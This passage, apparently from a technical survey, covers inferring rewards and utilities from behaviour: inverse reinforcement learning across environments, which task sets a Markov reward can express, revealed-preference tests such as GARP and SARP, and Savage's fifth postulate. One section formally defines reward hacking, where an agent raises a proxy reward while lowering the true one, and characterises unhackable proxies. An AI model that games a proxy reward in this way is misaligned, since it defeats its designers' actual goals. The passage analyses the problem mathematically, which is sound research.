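Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version for an expert whose time is scarce. Their observer keeps a probability distribution over rewards and chooses the environment in which even the best single policy would, on average, fall furthest short of the policies optimal for each candidate reward. In one of their mazes, the expert avoids lava and walks to the nearest of three goal squares, so watching it repeatedly there reveals only one goal. After observing the expert in three mazes chosen by their method, the observer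 had located all three goals and most of the lava.

### Adding a reward the observer knows

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward of a state into an unknown part that stays the same across tasks, such as a driver's courtesy to pedestrians, and a known part that changes with the task, such as a reward for completing a parking manoeuvre. The human maximizes the sum of the two.

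The known task reward changes what the observer can learn about indifference, because a person whose unknown reward is constant maximizes the task reward alone instead of behaving arbitrarily. The task reward also fixes the unit of the unknown reward, which is then ambiguous only up to an added constant.

The algorithm fixes the reward of one reference state at 0 and lets the person either remain in their current state or move permanently to the reference state. It then varies the task reward of the current state. If the person remains when the task reward is −0.3 and leaves when it is −0.4, the unknown part of that state's reward lies between 0.3 and 0.4. Since all states can be tested at once, the number of tasks grows as log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. The theorem also holds for a constant reward. It requires the person to value the task reward at exactly its stated size,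 because the observer measures all other rewards on that scale.

The paper also covers tasks that the learner doesn't choose. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the human demonstrates a better one whenever the proposal falls short by more than ε. The learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, where d is the number of reward parameters. This bound doesn't guarantee that the learner ever finds the reward, because if the same task keeps coming up, the learner can avoid further mistakes by copying the first demonstration.

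### Two environments with noisy choice

An agent that makes noisy choices reveals more in each environment, because its action frequencies show how strong its preferences are. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors, are typically enough to determine even a reward that depends on the action, up to a constant. They also allow for the case where no reward fits both.

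We can see how this works with the expert that chooses A as its next state 90% of the time, at τ = 1. Several rewards fitted it equally well in the first environment. They predict different behaviour when switching succeeds only half the time:

| Reward fitted in the first environment | Stays at A, or tries to switch at B, in the second |
|---|---|
| State reward | 81% |
| Log-policy reward | 90% |
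| Staying earns 0 | 95% |

With enough observations, the observer can tell which of these is right, if any. Behaviour in the two environments provides four numbers, the odds of staying in each state of each environment. A reward has only three numbers that matter, since adding a constant to it doesn't change behaviour. Solving the equations shows that a common reward exists only if the product of the odds of staying at A and at B is the same in both environments. If an expert stays 90% of the time in each state of the first environment, the product is 81. If it switches 90% of the time in the second, the product is 1/81, and no single reward fits both.

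*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) restates the condition on the two environments as a rank test on a matrix built from their transition probabilities and discount factors. If only the discount factor differs, the result depends on whether the actions have sufficiently different effects. In the two-state example they do, so watching a patient and an impatient agent with the same reward would be enough. If staying and switching led to the same next state, changing the discount factor would reveal nothing.

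Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of environments suffices if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A bonus for sunny days doesn't alter what the agent does in any environment where it can't affect the weather. A reward consisting only of that bonus is therefore trivial in all of these environments, even though it varies from state to state.

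### One optimal policy in almost every environment

So far, the observer has known the environment and tried to learn the reward. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an observer who knows the reward but not the environment. They calculate how many bits of information this observer gains about the environment by learning which policy is optimal, where one bit halves the range of possibilities.

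Suppose there are n states and m actions, and every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. They prove that, for any non-constant state reward, a deterministic optimal policy carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With two states and two actions, this is 2 bits. The environment is then described by four numbers, the probabilities of reaching state A after each action in each state. If A has the higher reward, the optimal action in each state is the one more likely to lead to A. Learning the policy therefore tells us the result of two comparisons, each equally likely beforehand to go either way.

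The proof first shows that two different policies rarely have the same value. The difference between their values is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. To show that it is not zero everywhere, Harwood and colleagues take a state in which the policies choose different actions. They construct an environment where one of these actions leads straight to the state with the highest reward and every other action in the environment leads to a random state. The policies then have different values, provided the highest reward is above the average. This step requires a non-constant reward. There are finitely many pairs of policies, so almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy.

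The other step shows that each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Swapping the effects of two policies' actions preserves volume and turns any environment where one policy is optimal into one where the other is. Since there are mⁿ deterministic policies, each is optimal in a fraction 1/mⁿ of the environments, and learning which one is optimal gives log mⁿ = n log m bits. The result also holds for rewards summed over a fixed number of steps, with a minor condition, and for long-run averages.

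The number of bits is the same for every non-constant state reward. A reward of 1 at A and 0 at B gives 2 bits, as does 0.501 at A and 0.5 at B, or a reward that favours B. Under a constant reward every policy is optimal everywhere, so learning that a policy is optimal gives 0 bits. The number of bits therefore separates constant from non-constant rewards but doesn't measure how strong a preference is or which state it favours. The observer gains 2 bits only if they already know the reward. If A and B are equally likely to be the better state, the same policy gives 1 bit, because the observer learns only that either both comparisons hold or both their opposites do.

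The equal shares also imply that every deterministic policy is the unique optimum for any given non-constant state reward in some environment. When staying kept the agent in place, no non-constant state reward made "always stay" the only optimal policy. But suppose the action called "stay" leads to A with probability 0.9 from both states, and "switch" does so with probability 0.1. Always staying is then the only optimal policy under a reward of 1 at A and 0 at B. If an observer may choose the environment to suit the behaviour, no behaviour can refute the claim that the agent is optimising a given reward, so requiring that reward to be non-constant is not enough to give the claim content.

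The theorem's "almost every" also excludes many environments that people build. Deterministic environments have zero volume in the space of all environments, so the theorem doesn't apply to a maze, where two routes are often equally short. An observer who already knows something about what the actions do will generally learn less than n log m bits. Harwood and colleagues consider only deterministic policies without memory and rewards that depend only on the state, and they leave nearly optimal policies to future work.

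### What has to stay the same

Combining environments rules out rewards only because the observer assumes that the agent's reward is the same in all of them. If each environment may have its own reward, the agent that headed for A and then for B may have preferred A in the first environment and B in the second. The assumption can fail. A mouse moved to a new maze may have become less hungry, and the two agents compared in Cao and colleagues' theorem might be different people with different tastes.

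An agent with a fixed reward can appear to contradict itself if the observer's list of states leaves out something the agent cares about. Suppose the state also records whether switching is reliable. There are now four states, and a single non-constant state reward, which gives 1 for being at A when switching is reliable or at B when it is not, fits both policies. Adding the environment's name to the state would allow a single non-constant reward to fit any agent whose policy in each environment has a non-constant state reward of its own, so the refutation holds only if the observer does not add it.

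The agent must also know how its actions work. If it wants to be at A but wrongly believes that the two buttons in the second environment have been swapped, it will press "switch" at A to remain there and "stay" at B to leave. These are the same actions that seemed to show a preference for B.

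## Requiring acceptable policies to be strictly better than all others

So far, an observer has watched an agent and looked for a reward to attribute to it. A designer training an agent does the reverse, starting with the desired behaviour and looking for a reward that will produce it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether such a reward always exists and proved that it does not. Their proof depends on requiring acceptable policies to be strictly better than all others, because if ties were allowed, a constant reward would work for any task.

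### Tasks as sets of policies

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximizes whatever reward she gives him. Alice may be happy with several ways of behaving, so she specifies her task as a non-empty set of acceptable deterministic policies. (They also study tasks that rank policies, or that rank sequences of states and actions.) A reward can express such a set in two ways:

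- In the equal version, all acceptable policies are optimal and every other policy is strictly worse.
- In the range version, the acceptable policies may differ in value, but each is strictly better than every unacceptable one.

A policy's value is measured from a fixed starting state. This also covers random starts, because Alice can add an initial state from which every action leads to the distribution over states she wants.

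In the two-state example, a policy's value is again its discounted visits multiplied by the rewards, but we now count visits for each state-action pair. The discounted visits, averaged over the two starting states, are as follows.

| Policy | Stay at A | Leave A | Stay at B | Leave B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to A and remain | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
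| Go to B and remain | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The average of the last two rows equals ¾ of the first row plus ¼ of the second. So under any reward, the average value of the two "go" policies is ¾ of the value of "always stay" plus ¼ of the value of "always switch". We call this the mixing identity.

Suppose Alice accepts every policy except "always switch". If staying earns 1 and switching earns 0, "always stay" is worth 2, the two "go" policies are worth 1.5 each, and "always switch" is worth 0. This reward satisfies the range version. No reward satisfies the equal version, because by the mixing identity any reward that gives the three acceptable policies the same value also gives that value to "always switch".

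If unacceptable policies only had to be no better than acceptable ones, instead of strictly worse, the zero reward would express every task in every environment, because it gives every policy a value of 0. So would any other trivial reward, and the agent could still do as it liked. Abel and colleagues point this out in their proof for rankings of policies, where they add a minimum gap so that the zero reward doesn't solve the problem. With the strict inequality, a trivial reward expresses only the task in which every policy is acceptable, and it is the right reward for that task.

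### Two tasks that no reward expresses

In the first counterexample, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. We can restate it by letting the agent in the two-state example always start at A. Alice accepts only "always stay". But "go to A and remain" also stays at A for ever, and differs only in what it would do at B. Both policies are worth twice the reward for staying at A, so no reward can separate them. (The indicator reward made "always stay" the unique optimum earlier because the agent could then start at B.)

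The second counterexample resembles XOR ("one or the other but not both"). There are two states and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to take each action in exactly one state. In the two-state example with a random start, the acceptable policies are "go to A and remain" and "go to B and remain". By the mixing identity, their average value lies between the values of "always stay" and "always switch". They therefore cannot both be strictly better than the other two policies, so the task fails in both the equal and range versions.

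The reason is that a reward of this kind cannot make the best action at A depend on what the agent does at B. If staying and leaving are both optimal at A, and both optimal at B, then every combination of them is optimal. Abel and colleagues observe that no choice of transition probabilities or discount factor makes the XOR task expressible with such a reward. A similar but more natural task is for a robot on a grid to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

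### A linear program that can answer "none"

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For the equal version it runs as follows.

1. Compute the discounted visits of each acceptable policy, as in the table above.
2. List the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state, and compute their visits too.
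3. Search for a reward and a margin ε that make all acceptable policies equal in value and every fringe policy worse by at least ε. Among these, choose the reward with the largest ε.
4. If the largest ε is above 0, return the reward. Otherwise return "none".

The zero reward satisfies every constraint in step 3 with ε = 0, so the program is always feasible. Step 4 rejects the zero reward. Ng and Russell's program was also always feasible for this reason, but it returned the zero reward as a valid answer.

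If Alice accepts only "go to A and remain", the fringe is "always stay" and "always switch". With rewards between −1 and 1, the best choice pays 1 for staying at A and for leaving B, and −1 for the other two actions. The acceptable policy is then worth 2 and both fringe policies 0, so ε is 2. This is the policy's indicator reward, stretched to run from −1 to 1. (The published pseudocode lists no bound on rewards, but the program needs one, as Ng and Russell's did.)

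For the XOR task, the fringe is again "always stay" and "always switch". The mixing identity means ε cannot exceed 0, so the program returns "none". It also returns "none" for "always stay" when the agent starts at A, because an acceptable policy and a fringe policy then have identical visits.

The first of these calculations did not include "go to B and remain", yet that policy came out worst, at −2. Checking the fringe is enough because changing one state's action at a time can turn any suboptimal policy into an optimal one without ever lowering its value. If the starting policy is acceptable, this path can't leave the acceptable set, since it would have to pass through the fringe, where every policy is worse. The optimum is therefore acceptable. If the starting policy is unacceptable, its path to the optimum must enter the acceptable set through the fringe, so it is no better than some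 fringe policy and therefore worse than every acceptable one.

Checking only an acceptable policy's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in one state, takes far less computation than checking every policy, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Each policy has only |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. (The bound printed in the proof omits the number of states, but the algorithm still runs in polynomial time.) This efficiency depends on letting rewards take any value. Deciding whether rewards of only 0 and 1 can produce a given ranking of policies is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

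Alice can also look for one reward that works in several environments by putting the constraints for all of them into a single program. Sometimes each environment has a suitable reward but no reward suits them all. Abel and colleagues give an example of two environments whose actions have swapped effects, so the same policy keeps the agent in one state in the first environment and in a different state in the second. They prove that no state reward suits both, and suspect that similar cases exist for other rewards. If rewards may depend on the action, the indicator reward works in both of these environments.

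### Which sets qualify

Skalse and Abate describe exactly which sets of policies can be the optimal set of some reward. Given a non-empty set of permitted actions in each state, all policies, including stochastic ones, that use only permitted actions form the optimal set of the shifted indicator reward, which gives 0 for permitted actions and −1 for the rest. Conversely, if every state has some chance of being the start, every optimal set has this form, because all optimal policies share the same action values and the permitted actions are those with the highest value in each state. The set of all policies is the only optimal set a trivial reward can have, so forbidding trivial rewards removes only that set.

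*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar result for deterministic policies and adds that the discount factor does not affect which sets qualify.

The two-state example has 15 non-empty sets of deterministic policies. Each state has three possible lists of optimal actions, so the equal version can express 3 × 3 = 9 of these sets. It can't express the XOR set, its complement ("always stay" and "always switch") or the four sets that leave out a single policy. A reward can make any one policy the unique worst, so the range version can also express those last four, which brings its total to 13.

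Abel and colleagues measured how often random tasks are expressible in somewhat larger environments. The default environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transition probabilities. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran both versions of the algorithm on each. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and the "spread" of the set.

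Spread measures how much the acceptable policies differ. To build a set, the researchers began with one policy and made others by changing its action in each state with a fixed probability. The most striking trend they found was that the share of expressible tasks fell as this probability rose. The share also fell as the number of acceptable policies grew. In nearly every setting some tasks were inexpressible, and tasks were expressible clearly more often in the range version than in the equal version. The researchers warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

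Skalse and Abate's condition explains the effect of spread. Two policies must differ in exactly one state to be the only optimal ones, because otherwise the agent could combine their actions into a third optimal policy. With four states and three actions, each of the 81 deterministic policies differs from 8 of the other 80 in exactly one state. If the agent may start in any state, a random pair of policies therefore has a one in ten chance of being expressible.

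The range version is no easier to satisfy when only two policies are acceptable. If one is worse than the other, changing its action in some single state improves it. The improved policy must also be acceptable, so it must be the other one. This means the two policies differ in only one state, and another reward could make both optimal. The advantage of the range version must therefore come from sets of three or more policies. The appendix is unclear on how common these sets were, because it gives two as the default size but also describes drawing the size at random.

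Another experiment tested whether a learning agent benefits from a reward designed this way. The environment was a 4 × 3 grid with a goal and a fire, where moves slipped off course 35% of the time. Alice accepted two very cautious policies, which never move directly towards safety near the fire but rely on slips to carry the agent past it. Over 50 runs, the agent quickly learned one of these policies from the designed reward. Under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended slightly further from the accepted policies, because that reward makes somewhat different policies optimal.

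### Policies with the same outcomes

The XOR counterexample is stronger evidence that rewards are limited. In the other, "always stay" and "go to A and remain" lead to exactly the same events when the agent starts at A, so it is hard to see what Alice could want from one that the other doesn't give her. Abel and colleagues also find the XOR case more interesting.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) builds this objection into its definition of a goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of a received reward. The paper defines a goal as a preference over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over probability distributions on histories. Someone prefers one policy to another if they prefer the histories it produces at every length from some point on. Two policies that produce the same histories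 are therefore interchangeable, so when the agent starts at A, nobody can have the goal of "always stay" as opposed to "go to A and remain".

They also object to defining goals by behaviour at all. If the goal is the policy, an intelligent agent only has to work out how to execute that policy or rewrite it in another form. The same objection applies to the indicator reward.

This reply does not apply to the XOR-like tasks, because their policies do produce different histories. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference corresponds to a reward for each step, with a discount that may vary from step to step, exactly when it satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, requires that adding the same step to the front of two histories multiply the strength of preference between them by a discount between 0 and 1.

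The goal "always do the same thing" breaks the fifth axiom. Someone with this goal is equally happy with a history of only staying and one of only switching. If one "stay" is added to the front of both, only the first is still uniform, so they now prefer it. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four axioms are enough, since the reward at each step can be the change in utility it causes. If the state records the agent's last action, a reward for repeating that action also works.

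In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe the rule linking policies to histories as one natural choice among several. They compare rewards to sentences whose meaning is a preference over policies, so two rewards mean the same thing if they order the policies in the same way. On this reading, all trivial rewards are synonyms that express indifference.

### Rewards with several dimensions

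In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) studies what Alice gains from using several rewards at once, with a minimum total for each. A policy is acceptable if it reaches every minimum, whether or not it is optimal. This makes the XOR task easy to express with two rewards. One gives +1 for each switch and has a minimum of 0.25, and the other gives −1 for each switch and has a minimum of −1. "Always stay" makes no switches and misses the first minimum, while "always switch" makes 2 discounted switches and misses the second. The two "go" policies make 0.5 discounted switches each and meet both.

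Miura excludes degenerate tasks, which he defines as those where an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have the same discounted visits. This rules out the unreachable-state case. He then shows that suitable rewards exist for every remaining task in which the listed policies are deterministic, and that Alice never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies.

Each policy's visits can be represented as a point. A reward and its minimum cut the space along a flat surface and allow only the points on one side. A set of these cuts can exclude an unacceptable point while keeping every acceptable one exactly when the unacceptable point lies outside the convex hull of the acceptable points. An unacceptable deterministic policy always lies outside the hull if its visits differ from those of every acceptable policy, because deterministic policies are at the corners of the region of all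 possible visits.

For deterministic policies, the requirement only rules out degenerate tasks. With stochastic policies, tasks can fail it in other ways. An agent that tosses a coin at every step averages half a discounted visit to each of the four state-action pairs. These visit counts are exactly halfway between those of "always stay" and "always switch", so no set of rewards, however large, can accept those two policies and reject the coin-tosser.

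With a single reward and a minimum, the condition is that the convex hulls of the acceptable and unacceptable points don't overlap. In the XOR task the hulls overlap, and the mixing identity gives the point where they cross. Constant rewards don't have to be ruled out separately here, because each one accepts all policies or none.

### Unhackable rewards

A designer may also train an agent on a proxy, a reward that only approximates the one they care about. If training raises the proxy's value while lowering the true value, the agent is reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may give equal value to two policies that the true reward ranks differently.

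The constant reward is therefore unhackable relative to every other reward. It never ranks one policy above another, so it never ranks them wrongly, but it is also useless for training.

The paper's abstract states that over all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. More precisely, the theorem shows that if two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial, they must be equivalent. Equivalent rewards rank all policies identically, as a reward and its double do. The theorem's exception for trivial rewards is also broader than the abstract's, because some trivial rewards are not constant.

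A policy's value is linear in its visits. The visits of policies that give every action some probability fill an open region of a flat space with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, two in our example, so a small change to any such policy can move its visits in any direction within that space. Each non-trivial reward has a direction in which its value rises fastest. If these directions differ for two rewards, the value of one rises and the value of the other falls along some direction, and the rewards are hackable. Two rewards are therefore unhackable only if their directions are the same, which makes them equivalent, or if one is trivial and has no direction.

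The theorem would be false if it allowed trivial rewards, because a constant reward and a reward for being at A are unhackable but not equivalent. Excluding trivial rewards also makes unhackability transitive. It otherwise isn't, because a constant reward is unhackable relative to both a reward for being at A and a reward for being at B, although those two are opposites. With trivial rewards excluded, two rewards are unhackable over all policies exactly when they are equivalent.

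The region only has to contain an open set of policies, so restricting attention to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't help. The constraint is looser with finitely many policies, as the paper shows in the same two-state environment. Of the 24 strict orderings of the four deterministic policies, 12 can be produced by a reward function, and for each of these a proxy can turn one of the inequalities into a tie. In the case below, the true reward is 0 for staying at A, 3 for leaving A, and 1 for either action at B. The proxy, taken from the paper, gives 2 for leaving B and is otherwise the same.

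| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A and remain | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always stay | 1 | 1 |
| Go to B and remain | 3 | 3 |
| Always switch | 4 | 5 |

The proxy gives equal value to one pair of policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it never reverses a ranking. On these four policies, the two rewards are therefore unhackable and not equivalent. A fifth, stochastic policy always leaves B and leaves A one time in twenty. Its proxy value is about 1.29 and its true value is about 0.76. An agent that switches to it from "always stay" gains on the proxy and loses on the true reward.

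*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive, because a proxy passes only if it is equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and his co-authors concede that it is arguably too strict. A policy that scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward counts against the proxy, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to find that policy.

The theorem for finite sets states that if at least two of the policies have different visits, every reward has a non-trivial, non-equivalent partner with which it is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding that the visits must not all lie on one line. For example, suppose the set contains only "go to A and remain" and "go to B and remain". Every non-trivial reward prefers one of the two policies, so any two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or hackable. A reward that ties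 the policies is unhackable with any of these rewards, but it is trivial on this set.

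## How economics rules out a constant utility function

Economists who study consumers observe prices and purchases instead of states and actions. A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good, and a utility function gives each bundle a number. Revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, concerns whether a consumer's purchases could come from maximizing some utility function. A utility function "rationalizes" the purchases if each bundle the consumer bought has at least as much utility as every bundle that cost no more at the time (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*).

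A constant utility function rationalizes any purchases, just as a constant reward makes every policy optimal.

Suppose there are two goods. When good 1 costs 2 and good 2 costs 1, the consumer buys two units of good 1, the bundle (2, 0). When the prices are swapped, she buys two units of good 2, the bundle (0, 2).

| Prices | Bundle she buys | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
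| (2, 1) | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 |

Each time, she could have bought the other bundle and kept half her money. Under a constant utility function this wasn't a mistake, because neither the other bundle nor anything she could buy with the money left over would make her better off.

Forbidding constant utility functions doesn't help. If (2, 0) and (0, 2) have a utility of 1 and every other bundle has a utility of 0, the function isn't constant, but both purchases still have the highest utility. The same construction works for any finite list of purchases, so requiring a non-constant function doesn't rule out any of them. A less contrived function also fits the example. If utility is the total number of units up to a maximum of 2, the consumer wants two items, doesn't care which, and has no use for more.

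### Local non-satiation

Economists exclude all these functions with one assumption. A utility function is locally non-satiated if, however close we look around any bundle, some other bundle there has higher utility. The consumer can then always do better through some slight change. (As printed, the definition in Demuynck and Hjertstrand asks for a better bundle in *some* neighbourhood, which could be the whole space. That is too weak. A utility that is 0 up to a total of 10 units and rises from there would pass, and it rationalizes both purchases in the example.)

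At prices (2, 1), the consumer spends 4 on the bundle (2, 0), when (0, 2) would have cost 2. If her utility function is locally non-satiated, some bundle very close to (0, 2) is better than it and still costs less than 4. She chose (2, 0) when she could have bought that nearby bundle, so (2, 0) is at least as good as the nearby bundle and strictly better than (0, 2). At prices (1, 2) she buys (0, 2), and the same argument makes (0, 2) strictly better than (2, 0). These rankings contradict each other, so no locally non-satiated utility function rationalizes her purchases.

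Afriat's theorem states that contradictions of this type are the only obstacle. It goes back to Afriat (1964), *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a discussion paper published in a journal in 1967. Samuelson and Houthakker had assumed that the observer knows what the consumer would buy at all prices, but Afriat needed only a finite list of purchases.

Bundle x is directly revealed preferred to y if the consumer bought x when y cost no more. It is revealed preferred to y if a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, the consumer never bought y when x cost strictly less. A finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some locally non-satiated utility function rationalizes it. Hal Varian named the axiom when he restated this theorem in 1982, and he supplied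 a fast way to check it.

The theorem also shows that if any such function exists, so does one that is continuous, concave and increasing in the quantities. Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that purchases at fixed unit prices cannot test these further properties. Assuming that more is always better therefore excludes only the purchases that local non-satiation already excludes.

An equivalent condition, the Afriat inequalities, shows where the constant function would otherwise enter. For each purchase t, the analyst looks for a utility level Uₜ and a positive number λₜ (unrelated to the λ of the linear programs) such that, for every other purchase s,

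Uₛ − Uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s − cost of bundle t, both at the prices of purchase t)

λₜ is the utility of one more unit of money. In the example, the inequalities are U₂ − U₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and U₁ − U₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λ's are positive. If the λ's could be 0, setting them all to 0 and making all the utilities equal would satisfy the inequalities for every list of purchases, so the test would never fail. The analyst can require each λ to be at least 1, for the same reason that Komanduru and Honorio could fix their margin at 1.

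### What the analyst fixes in advance

Non-satiation has testable implications here because the analyst knows the prices, and so knows which bundles the consumer passed over and how much money each would have left her. In a Markov decision process with few actions, there may be no slightly better alternative to the action the agent rejected.

A single purchase always satisfies GARP, and so does any list of purchases at unchanged prices. If x is revealed preferred to y at those prices, x costs at least as much as y, so the consumer can't have bought y when x was cheaper. Purchases can violate GARP only if prices change, just as an observer of "always stay" needed a second environment to refute its indicator reward.

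The analyst must also decide what counts as a separate good. Let good 1 be ice cream and good 2 soup, and suppose the consumer made the first purchase on a hot day and the second on a cold one. If the analyst counts hot-day and cold-day ice cream as different goods, the contradiction disappears. The consumer may value ice cream at 3 and soup at 1 on hot days, and the reverse on cold days. With 4 to spend, her best purchase is (2, 0) on the hot day and (0, 2) on the cold one. An analyst who separates goods by occasion can explain any purchases, so the test can rule something out only if the analyst limits such distinctions.

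A failed test shows that a fixed utility function and non-satiation can't both hold, but not which one is wrong. A consumer who wants any two items and has no use for money fails the test even though her preferences are consistent. This is a small worry for ordinary shoppers, because they can spend money left over from one purchase on something else.

### Requiring each purchase to be the unique best

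GARP permits ties. If both goods cost 1 and the consumer buys (2, 0) one day and (0, 2) the next, a utility equal to the total number of units rationalizes both purchases. If we instead require each purchase to be strictly better than everything else the consumer could have afforded, no utility function can rationalize both, since each bundle would have to be strictly better than the other.

The matching condition is Houthakker's (1950) strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP), which forbids every cycle of revealed preference among different bundles. GARP already forbids any cycle in which, at some step, the consumer bought one bundle when the next cost strictly less. SARP therefore adds only a ban on cycles in which, whenever the consumer bought a bundle, the next one cost exactly the same.

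*Testing Strictly Concave Rationality* (Matzkin and Richter, 1987) proved that SARP is also sufficient. Any finite list of purchases that satisfies it fits a continuous, strictly increasing and strictly concave utility function. Strict concavity means that a mixture of two different bundles has a higher utility than the corresponding average of their utilities. Two bundles therefore can't tie for best, because the bundle halfway between them would be affordable and better. The paper contrasts this with the earlier results of Afriat, Diewert and Varian, whose utility functions could "only weakly generate" the purchases.

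Uniqueness excludes the constant function even without non-satiation, provided the consumer can afford more than one bundle. The consumer in the first example could afford both bundles each time, which is enough. But uniqueness also rules out the behaviour of a shopper who considers two brands equally good, finds them at the same price, and buys one this week and the other next week, even though her choices show no sign of confusion and satisfy GARP.

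### Savage's fifth postulate

Leonard Savage met the same problem in the theory of decisions under uncertainty. In *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), an act is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state of the world, and a state is a complete way things might turn out. Savage starts from a person's preferences between acts and lays down postulates for them. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, describe the representation theorem as the culmination of the project. By this theorem, preferences that satisfy the postulates determine a probability for each event and a utility for each consequence, and the person prefers the acts with higher expected utility.

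A person who is indifferent between all acts satisfies Savage's first four postulates. Savage says that such a person "simply doesn't care what happens to him", and finds the case imaginable but uninteresting. The fifth postulate, P5, excludes it by requiring that the person strictly prefer at least one consequence to another. Savage calls this assumption innocuous, arguing that a situation without any worthwhile prize would be too trivial to study.

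The rest of Savage's theory depends on ruling out a constant utility function, because he defines probability through bets. In his example, someone is about to open two eggs, one brown and one white, and we offer him a dollar if the egg he picks is good. If he stakes the dollar on the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good. More generally, event A is no more probable than event B for a person if, whenever he prefers one prize to another, he doesn't prefer staking the better prize on A to staking it on B.

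If the person prefers no prize to any other, this condition holds for every pair of events. Every event then counts as no more probable than any other, so even a certain event counts as no more probable than an impossible one. No numerical probabilities can match this ordering, because a certain event must have probability 1 and an impossible one 0.

Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, writes out the proofs and uses P5 to show that certainty is strictly more probable than impossibility and that any two events are comparable. Without P5, the proof of the first result fails. The second still holds, but only because every event then counts as at least as probable as every other.

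We could ignore the definition by bets and look for probabilities and utilities that reproduce the person's preferences. For a person who is indifferent between all acts, a constant utility does this with any probabilities. Whether he thinks the chance of rain is 1% or 99%, all his acts have the same expected utility, so we can't infer his beliefs from his preferences.

### Telling a strict preference from a tie

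P5 requires a strict preference, but an observer sees only choices. A person who takes x when y is also on offer may prefer x, or may be indifferent and have had to take one of them. Indifference among all the options could explain any series of choices, even a circular one, so choices alone cannot show that a person satisfies P5.

Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, notes that economists usually get round this by assuming that an indifferent person will visibly choose at random. Danan finds this assumption hard to justify, because an indifferent person loses nothing by always taking x. The noisy-choice model makes a similar assumption about an agent with a constant reward.

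Savage suggested a different test, in which the tester adds a small bonus, such as a little money, to the option the person rejected. If the person was indifferent, he should now switch to that option, however small the bonus. If he strictly preferred his original choice, a small enough bonus should not change it. Savage thought this better than asking the person how he feels, because he wanted decisions alone to determine preference. But he conceded that the test is partly circular, since the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus.

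If the person values a one-cent bonus and still takes x over y plus a cent, he strictly prefers x to y. If he switches to y plus a cent, we learn only that any preference he has for x is worth no more than a cent. Smaller bonuses could lower that limit, but no finite number of them could establish an exact tie.

Danan works out what the test has to assume, using a consumer who always chooses the bundle with the larger total quantity and, when totals are equal, the one with more of good 1. Offered (1, 1) and (0, 2), she takes (1, 1). If we add 0.01 of good 2 to the rejected bundle, she switches, and she would do so for any addition, however small. At least three sets of tastes fit everything she does:

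- She cares about the total first and about good 1 second, so she strictly prefers (1, 1).
- She cares only about the total and breaks ties in favour of good 1 out of habit.
- She is indifferent between all bundles and follows her rule for no reason.

The bonus test gives the second answer. Danan proves that only this answer makes her tastes both continuous and locally non-satiated. Continuity rules out the first answer, in which an arbitrarily small bonus overrides a strict preference, and non-satiation rules out the third.

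The test therefore can't detect a person who is indifferent to everything, because he is also indifferent to the bonus. If he keeps taking x out of habit, whatever bonus we add to y, the tester will conclude that he strictly prefers x. Anyone who relies on the test has already assumed that the utility function isn't constant.

In *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, Bouacida (2021) ran a version of the test in a laboratory with 214 people. They chose between four paid tasks (adding numbers, checking spelling, copying and a memory task) from each of the 11 possible menus of two or more. They could select several tasks from a menu, and the experimenter drew one of those at random for them to do. Each person went through the menus once without a bonus and once with a bonus of one cent, which grew with the number of tasks selected.

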